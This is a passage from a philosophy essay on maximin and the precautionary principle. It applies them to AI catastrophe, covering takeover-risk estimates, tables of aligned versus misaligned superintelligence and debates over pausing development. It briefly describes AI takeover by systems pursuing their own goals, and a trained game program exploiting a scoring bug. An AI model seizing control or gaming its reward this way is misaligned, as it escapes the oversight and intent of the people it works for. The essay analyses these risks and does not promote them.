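Act 3 now nearly dominates the others. It is at most 0.6 worse than either of them in States 2 and 3, and at least 12 better in State 1. Hubin calls this quasi-dominance and thinks that everyone accepts it as a reason to choose an act, provided that the states in which the act does much better are not negligibly unlikely. The probabilities matter here because a nearly dominant act, unlike a dominant one, can leave the chooser slightly worse off than another act would have.

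With these utilities, Act 3 has the highest expected utility whenever the probability of State 1 is above about 4.4%, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two states. If the dollar amounts were the utilities, the threshold would be about 32%. So Harsanyi is largely right that the two rules agree where maximin is reasonable. But a person who can't assign a probability to State 1 may still be confident that it is not a one-in-a-thousand possibility, and that is enough to favor Act 3. If that confidence is mistaken, choosing Act 3 loses at most 0.6 in utility.

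Minimax regret also selects Act 3, as does Hurwicz's rule unless the weight on the best outcome is above about 0.96. This agreement may reassure a defender of maximin, but it also suggests that Act 3 is a good choice because of the conditions, and that maximin is only one of several ways to arrive at it.

Hubin doubts that the second condition often holds. As he reads it, each gain above the minimum must be worth at least as much as all later gains combined, as with gains worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, whose total never exceeds 1. He thinks this is absurd for any reasonable minimum. Most Americans have more than they need, and they don't regard a $5,000 raise as only insignificantly better than a $500 one.

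Hubin's demand that the gains be almost worthless is probably stricter than Rawls requires. An employee can care a good deal about the difference between the two raises and still find both trivial compared with the prospect of serfdom. The relevant comparison is between the largest possible gain and the loss. However, the more the gains matter, the more the choice depends on how likely the loss is, and people in the original position know nothing about that. Hubin's condition is too strong for most decisions, but it is closer to what a complete absence of probabilities would require.

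He also raises a dilemma about where to set the minimum. A scholar needs less money than someone whose aim in life is to win the America's Cup, and cautious people behind the veil of ignorance should prepare for having the more expensive aim. If they set the minimum that high, no society may be able to guarantee it, since adopting maximin doesn't raise any of the numbers in the table. But if they set it low enough for a society to guarantee, they will care about getting more than the minimum.

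A 2013 article in *Economics and Philosophy* answers that the satisfactory minimum is not a quantity of goods. Rawls's text partly supports this reading. He calls his argument "practically decisive" once he has established the priority of liberty, because people will then not want to risk their basic liberties for greater wealth. Whatever their aims, they also have an interest in remaining free to revise them. On this view, the scholar and the sailor need the same minimum, and examples about raises are irrelevant.

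The answer does not meet an objection from the philosopher R. M. Hare, which Hubin takes up. If people mainly want to be sure of a minimum, they could guarantee it and then maximise utility above it. Suppose 4 is enough and they must choose between (5, 6, 8) and (4, 22, 36). They would choose the first under maximin and the second under Hare's proposal. They need not know where the minimum lies, because they can leave that to later legislators.

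Hare can include the basic liberties in the minimum. Rawls considers a similar arrangement, which keeps equal liberty and fair equality of opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he admits that the case for the difference principle against this alternative is "less evident" than the case for the liberties. His third condition helps explain why, since it is harder to find an outcome that nobody could accept once both options protect everyone's liberties.

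### Why precaution needs realistic threats

Defenders of the precautionary principle face similar counterexamples. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify what governments should do, so some philosophers have turned to maximin to decide.

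In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adopts Rawls's three conditions and adds a fourth, that the outcomes considered be in some adequate sense realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he thinks the resulting principle fits ordinary judgements about buying insurance as well as environmental cases such as climate change. He argues that people who disagree about climate policy can accept the same principle and differ only over whether its conditions hold, for instance because they disagree about which outcomes are unacceptable.

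Insurance is an awkward example for him. A small premium against a ruinous fire satisfies the second and third conditions, but buying it is a decision under risk, where the probabilities are known, so the first fails. Climate change fits better to the extent that nobody can give reliable probabilities for its worst effects. Even there, the second condition is controversial, because strict limits on emissions might be expensive. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this reading, someone can care about the cost of precaution and still satisfy the condition, though a critic will ask why no gain could be large enough.

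*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) reports an objection by the philosopher Neil Manson that shows why the fourth condition is needed. Manson considers a principle that calls for precautions whenever an activity might conceivably cause a catastrophe. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of caution. Likewise, any precaution might conceivably cause a catastrophe itself.

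Suppose a government is considering banning genetically modified crops because they might conceivably destroy an ecosystem. It is also conceivable that a blight will strike and only modified crops could prevent a famine. If every conceivable catastrophe counts, banning the crops and allowing them both have a catastrophic worst outcome. Maximin then either produces a tie or makes the decision depend on which imagined catastrophe is slightly worse. If there is evidence for only one of the two dangers, the fourth condition excludes the other.

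Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard of evidence for a threat is too high, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it. The bioethicist David Resnik (not the logician whose table appears above) asks only for a plausible threat, one that scientists can support by analogy, precedent or explanatory power. He allows that a plausible threat may still be almost impossible. That seems too weak for maximin, because near-dominance fails when the bad state's probability is negligible. A better standard would require enough evidence to show that the threat's probability is not negligible. Someone can know this without being able to say whether the probability is 2% or 20%, so the requirement is compatible with the first condition, although it brings back a rough judgement of probability.

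The fourth condition cannot help when both dangers are realistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle paralyses its followers, since regulating and not regulating both carry risks. Defenders reply that only severe threats count, and that the harms on the two sides are seldom equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel studied supposedly excessive precautions and found that most of them were limited and easy to reverse. One was a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Precautions like this easily satisfy the second condition because they give up little, but they are weak evidence about precautions that give up a lot, such as rejecting a crop that could feed people.

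*There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a different objection, that no single decision rule captures what careful people do. The paper draws on precautionary practices in navigation, which suit different stages of dealing with a problem and can't be ranked from weak to strong. For example, a captain who posts a lookout in fog is trying to learn more before choosing, and a rule for picking a row from a completed decision table can't help at that stage. This is a good objection to the claim that Gardiner has found the core of precaution, but it leaves open whether maximin is reasonable once the table is complete and his conditions hold.

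### The dispute over incoherence

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no precautionary decision rule can be combined with other reasonable principles of choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) sets out the argument and disputes its premises. Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and non-fatal ones. He assumes any precautionary rule implies at least that, when two acts each have a non-negligible chance of an equally bad fatal outcome and one chance is sufficiently higher, the chooser should prefer the act with the lower chance.

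He adds three assumptions: that the chooser can rank all the acts, that the ranking respects dominance, and that risks and benefits can balance. The disputed assumption is the last, which requires that when a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a less good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel illustrates this, if we treat −10 as the fatal outcome.

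| Outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the first act | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Probability under the second act | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both acts have an expected value of 0, so someone who weighs risks against benefits in this way finds them equally good. But if a difference of ten percentage points is enough, the precautionary premise requires the same person to prefer the second act, which is inconsistent with finding the two equally good.

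Boyer-Kassem makes three objections:

- Peterson assumes that the chooser knows all the possible outcomes. Many advocates want to use the principle when this is not so, as when nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer.
- The balancing assumption begs the question, because advocates of precaution believe that some outcomes are too bad for benefits to make up for.
- The precautionary premise considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose that one way of repairing a leaking nuclear plant kills the repair team in a single state with a probability of 10%, while another kills them in any of six states with a probability of 5% each. The premise favors the second method, although it is three times as dangerous.

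The third objection is convincing against Peterson's wording, though he could probably answer it by adding up the fatal states. The first objection doesn't help a defender of maximin, who also needs a list of the possible outcomes.

Peterson suggested in reply that he could extend his theorem to outcomes that people cannot compare in value. Boyer-Kassem doubted it and stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) then carried out the extension. Stewart drops the assumptions about ranking and dominance and allows that some probabilities and some values cannot be compared. Instead of exact balancing, he assumes only that for at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, just one of which is catastrophic, a person may choose the act that is sufficiently more likely to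 end in catastrophe.

This contradicts the precautionary premise almost directly, so the theorem is less surprising than its generality suggests. It is useful because it shows how little a critic has to assume. Suppose two operations can each end in full recovery, partial recovery or death, and the first has a somewhat higher risk of death but a far better chance of full recovery. Anyone who thinks a patient may reasonably choose the first has accepted Stewart's assumption, and so must give up the precautionary premise as a general principle.

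Gardiner's principle is harder to refute in this way. The patient knows which operation is more dangerous, and Gardiner restricts maximin to cases where such knowledge is missing or very insecure. Stewart thinks any precautionary principle would plausibly imply something like the premise wherever people can compare the likelihoods. That is a fair assumption about a principle meant for every decision, but a follower of Gardiner can use another rule whenever the likelihoods are known. Maximin itself doesn't imply the premise either, because death is the worst outcome of both operations and maximin therefore ranks them equally.

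Stewart suggests a way to combine weighing and caution. The chooser first keeps only the acts that have the highest expected utility under at least one probability assignment still under consideration. The chooser then applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to these and takes the one whose lowest expected utility is highest.

Suppose, using Hubin's utilities, that the chooser knows only that the probability of State 1 is no more than 5%. All three acts survive the first stage, and their lowest expected utilities are about 4.7, 4.5 and 5.1, so the chooser takes Act 3. If the chooser knows that the probability is no more than 1%, Act 3 is never the best and drops out, as it does for any upper limit below about 1.6%. The first stage therefore works much like Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic, and makes that requirement more precise.

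Other philosophers, including Paul Bartha, reverse the order, so that people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected utility. This resembles Hare's proposal. Stewart notes an objection to both orders, that a very large advantage at the second stage should sometimes justify a small sacrifice at the first.

### Four questions

Together, the conditions and the objections to them suggest four questions to ask before relying on maximin:

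1. Are the probabilities unknown, or too insecure to use?
2. Does the act with the best worst outcome guarantee a result good enough that further gains matter little?
3. Could each of the other acts lead to an outcome that the chooser could hardly accept?
4. Is there evidence that this threat is more than conceivable, and is the cautious act free of equally grave and realistic threats of its own?

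| Case | Unknown probabilities | Good enough minimum | Intolerable alternatives | Realistic threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resnik's table | yes | no | no | no grave threat |
| The same table, when $1.50 buys life-saving medicine | yes | yes | yes | depends on the evidence for S1 |
| Harsanyi's flight to Chicago | no | no | yes | yes, but very unlikely |
| Cheap insurance against a ruinous fire | no | yes | yes | yes |

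A "no" is a reason not to rely on maximin, but the cautious act may still be justified. The homeowner can still have good reason to insure, because losing the house would be much worse than paying the premium.

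## Judging worst-case arguments about AI catastrophe

Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe consider how likely it is, which maximin ignores, though they can sound as if they are applying maximin because they dwell on the worst that could happen. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would run things, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. A week later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said that the risk over the next year looked more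 like 10% than 1%.

Expected utility can support a warning about AI takeover. If takeover has utility −100 and carrying on as now has utility 0, a gamble with a 10% chance of takeover and a 90% chance of success is worth taking only if success has a utility above about 11. If takeover is ten times as bad, success must have a utility above about 111. The counterexamples to maximin don't affect this reasoning, because it weights takeover by its probability as well as its badness, so a critic has to dispute the 10% or the utilities.

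The philosopher Huw Price also takes probability into account. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he applies to AI a safety rule that he finds in fields from aviation to zoo-keeping: the worse a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before people can ignore it. Under maximin, they could never ignore it. Even a call for a pause doesn't have to rely on maximin. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland wants to hold back dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. A strict follower of maximin could not resume development even then, because high confidence still leaves catastrophe possible.

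### Arguments that do appeal to the rule

Cass Sunstein, whose objection to strong precautionary principles came up earlier, has explicitly considered maximin for AI. In discussing decisions under ignorance in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. If nobody does, he argues, the possibility of catastrophe is one reason for aggressive precautions.

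He worries mainly that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser harms, some of them 90% likely. Removing any of these dangers is possible but expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes first and may have nothing left for the harms that are very likely to happen.

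In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy, though attractive under certain conditions. In the later essay, despite his objections to the rule, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He holds this for AI as for pandemics, even if people end up taking too many precautions. This is consistent with his objections, because strong measures can stop well short of eliminating the worst case. But he reaches this conclusion by judgement, and says that no simple rule settles the hardest cases.

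Other writers use the precautionary principle without maximin. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the version found in international law. It argues that AI's threat to humanity could in theory require precautionary regulation because the scientific debate about it is unsettled, and that opponents treat the same uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* describes the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act as an official application of the principle. Like the Rio Declaration, these arguments don't specify how much a government should give up, whereas maximin gives an extreme answer to that question.

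### How the list of states decides

Suppose the world's governments must jointly decide whether to allow superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Such a system is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intended, and misaligned otherwise. The utilities below are illustrative.

| | Misaligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −100 | 100 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

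Maximin compares −100 with 0 and halts. It would also halt if aligned AI were worth a million.

The zeros are correct only if halting is safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), pointing out that without superintelligence about 170,000 people a day will go on dying of disease, ageing and other causes, and that humanity will still face other threats to its survival, which AI might help to avert. So the table needs a state in which, for example, an engineered pandemic wipes out humanity unless advanced AI stops it. It arguably also needs one in which people lose control of AI only partly, with results almost as bad as a complete loss.

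| | Misaligned | Aligned | Disaster that AI would prevent | Partial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −100 | 100 | 50 | −90 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

| States on the list | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| the first two | halt | halt |
| the first three | tie | build |
| all four | tie | halt |

With three states, both acts have a minimum of −100. The second-worst outcome is 50 for building and 0 for halting, so building ranks higher under leximin. Adding the fourth state lowers building's second-worst outcome to −90, so halting ranks higher again.

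Someone who maximises expected utility is much less sensitive to which possible states are on the list. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 30% and the chance of alignment is 70%, so that building has an expected utility of 40 and halting 0. Moving one percentage point from the aligned state to the preventable disaster increases building's lead over halting to 40.5. Moving another to partial loss of control reduces the lead to 38.6. Under leximin, the same two additions reverse the choice twice, however improbable they are.

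A small change in the value assigned to the pandemic also breaks the tie under maximin. At −99 the rule selects halting, and at −101 it selects building. This is Manson's objection again, and considering only realistic threats may not answer it here, because both building and halting may carry realistic threats.

### Making the worst outcome less likely

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that following maximin would mean "partying as if there were no tomorrow". No act can completely rule out extinction. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, people can improve the worst case only by enjoying themselves more before it happens.

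The remark is correct on that assumption, but some futures may be worse than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes one in which the whole solar system supports a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. If that is possible, a follower of maximin should try to rule it out rather than party. But this creates a worse problem for maximin than the party. An act certain to end humanity painlessly would have a better worst outcome than any act that left such a future possible, however unlikely, so maximin would favor it.

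Under either assumption, making the worst outcome less likely does not improve an option's maximin ranking. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% is an enormous achievement, but the worst case stays the same because extinction remains possible. Suppose that safety work achieves this cut but lowers utility by one unit in every state.

| | Misaligned either way (1%) | Misaligned only without the safety work (9%) | Aligned either way (90%) |
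|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Build after safety work | −101 | 99 | 99 |

Maximin favors building now because its worst outcome is −100, while the worst outcome of doing the safety work first is −101. Leximin agrees. But doing the work first has an expected utility of 97, compared with 80 for building now. Someone with no view of the probabilities can still see the mistake by using minimax regret, because the largest regret is 1 from doing the work and 199 from skipping it. If the work had no downside, maximin would be indifferent to it, though leximin would recommend it.

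Bostrom's alternative, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe ends intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. In the table, maxipok favors the safety work, which raises the probability of an OK outcome from 90% to 99%.

MacAskill and Assadi object that Maxipok ignores how good the OK outcomes are. They imagine that terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases, and that a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse at all later times. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice. But if survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without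 the government and 95 with it.

They split the effect of an act into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with the subscript *b* for the status quo and *x* for the act:

change in expected value = (*Pₓ* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *Pₓ*(*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the first part. That would do little harm if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilisations would drift towards the best path. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. Groups with different values might divide up space and use their shares well or badly, which would allow futures of every intermediate value. Advanced AI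 might also let a government preserve its institutions indefinitely.

The world government example shows that maxipok can go wrong, though Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb. The example depends on the risk being small. If the chance of extinction without the world government were above 5%, expected value would also favor the government. So maxipok and expected value will often agree when the risk is as high as Christiano's figure for a takeover.

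In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to reduce the chance of disaster. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build it.

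Under maximin, a six-week delay achieves nothing, because theft and misalignment are still possible afterwards. By expected value, it could be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. For a high estimate of the harm from waiting, suppose that AI would end all of the 170,000 daily deaths and that the delay postpones this by the full six weeks. About seven million people would die in the meantime, or roughly 0.09% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.09 percentage points.

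The pause probably does less harm than this, because Anthropic's other research continues. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. If the benefits are also delayed by only three days, the threshold falls below 0.01 percentage points. Lifland doubts that pauses of this length can make the overall risk very small, which he thinks would take many years of slower development. He may be right, but such a pause could still be worthwhile.

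### The four questions applied to AI

The checklist for relying on maximin gives mixed answers for AI. Take the cautious act to be a worldwide halt to superintelligence.

A person who is confident that the risk is nearer 10% than 1% is not completely ignorant of the probabilities. A defender of maximin can object that Christiano's 10% is a personal judgement with no record of past takeovers behind it, and Sunstein's unanswered question about the next 50 years also suggests that the probabilities are unknown. But Sunstein himself thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range. They can then use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which compares the lowest expected utility of each option across that range. In the two-state table, building has a lowest expected utility of 20 if the chance of misalignment is at most 40%, and −20 if it could be as high as 60%. The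 choice then depends on the top of the range, which people can at least argue about.

The hardest question is whether the forgone benefits are small. Bostrom argues that they are immense for people now alive. He assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be one in three. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

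Life expectancy is not the same as utility, and Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Rawls's second condition requires much more than ordinary caution, however. A 10% risk of death would be too high only if 1,400 years of life were worth at most about 11% more than 40. A healthy young person who wants only a normal lifespan might feel that way, but someone who is dying would not, and Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favors launching sooner in his models, while the maximin rule, which Rawls distinguished from it as one of two "very different things", favors halting.

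Critics object to what Bostrom leaves out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral perspective, which counts only existing people, and would not endorse it all things considered. If future generations count, extinction is vastly worse than a delay, and Bostrom notes his own earlier finding that even very long delays can be best from that perspective if they reduce the risk.

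A delay also postpones most of the benefits rather than eliminating them. In many of Bostrom's models, the best policy is to develop the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment so that researchers can test the actual system. A permanent halt would therefore forgo large benefits, at least for people alive today, while a short pause may forgo little.

There is less dispute about whether building superintelligence could lead to an outcome that people could hardly accept. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after an AI takeover. An opponent can say that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive still faces death from old age, which is also hard to accept. But deaths spread over a lifetime leave children and institutions behind, and extinction doesn't, so the two outcomes are not equally bad unless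 only the length of existing lives matters.

The judgement of researchers like Christiano seems enough to make a takeover more than merely conceivable, even though the scientific debate continues. But halting has realistic dangers too, including engineered pandemics that AI might have stopped. Halting also secures the zeros in the table only if everyone does it. If one company or country stops alone, others may build the misaligned system anyway, so −100 appears in both rows. Amodei thinks a pause is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Given the same rivalry, Lifland thinks the United States should pause research soon to show China that it is serious, and try to negotiate a slowdown for both countries.

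Any single AI policy is difficult to defend by maximin. A worldwide halt long enough to remove the danger would deprive many living people of something they care about a great deal. A short pause requires little sacrifice but leaves the worst outcome possible. Advocates of either can still have a good case, but they have to argue about how likely the catastrophe is and how much their policy would reduce that risk.

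### When something is looking for the weak point

Worst-case assumptions are easier to defend in engineering when an adversary is involved. A bridge designer can ask how often storms of a given strength occur and, as in Price's rule, ignore a failure that is improbable enough for its severity, because wind damage doesn't depend on anyone finding the weakest bolt. But if one window in a hundred is unlocked, a burglar with time to try them all will get in, even though a randomly chosen window is 99% likely to be locked. An optimising system can also find rare weaknesses, without any hostility. A program trained to score points in a game may find a bug that awards them for nothing, even if random play would almost never trigger it. In these cases, assuming the worst is a prediction about what the searcher will find, as it is about an opponent's play in a zero-sum game. The prediction still depends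 on what the searcher can do. If a burglar has only ten minutes, the designer needs to plan for the worst opening that someone could find in that time.
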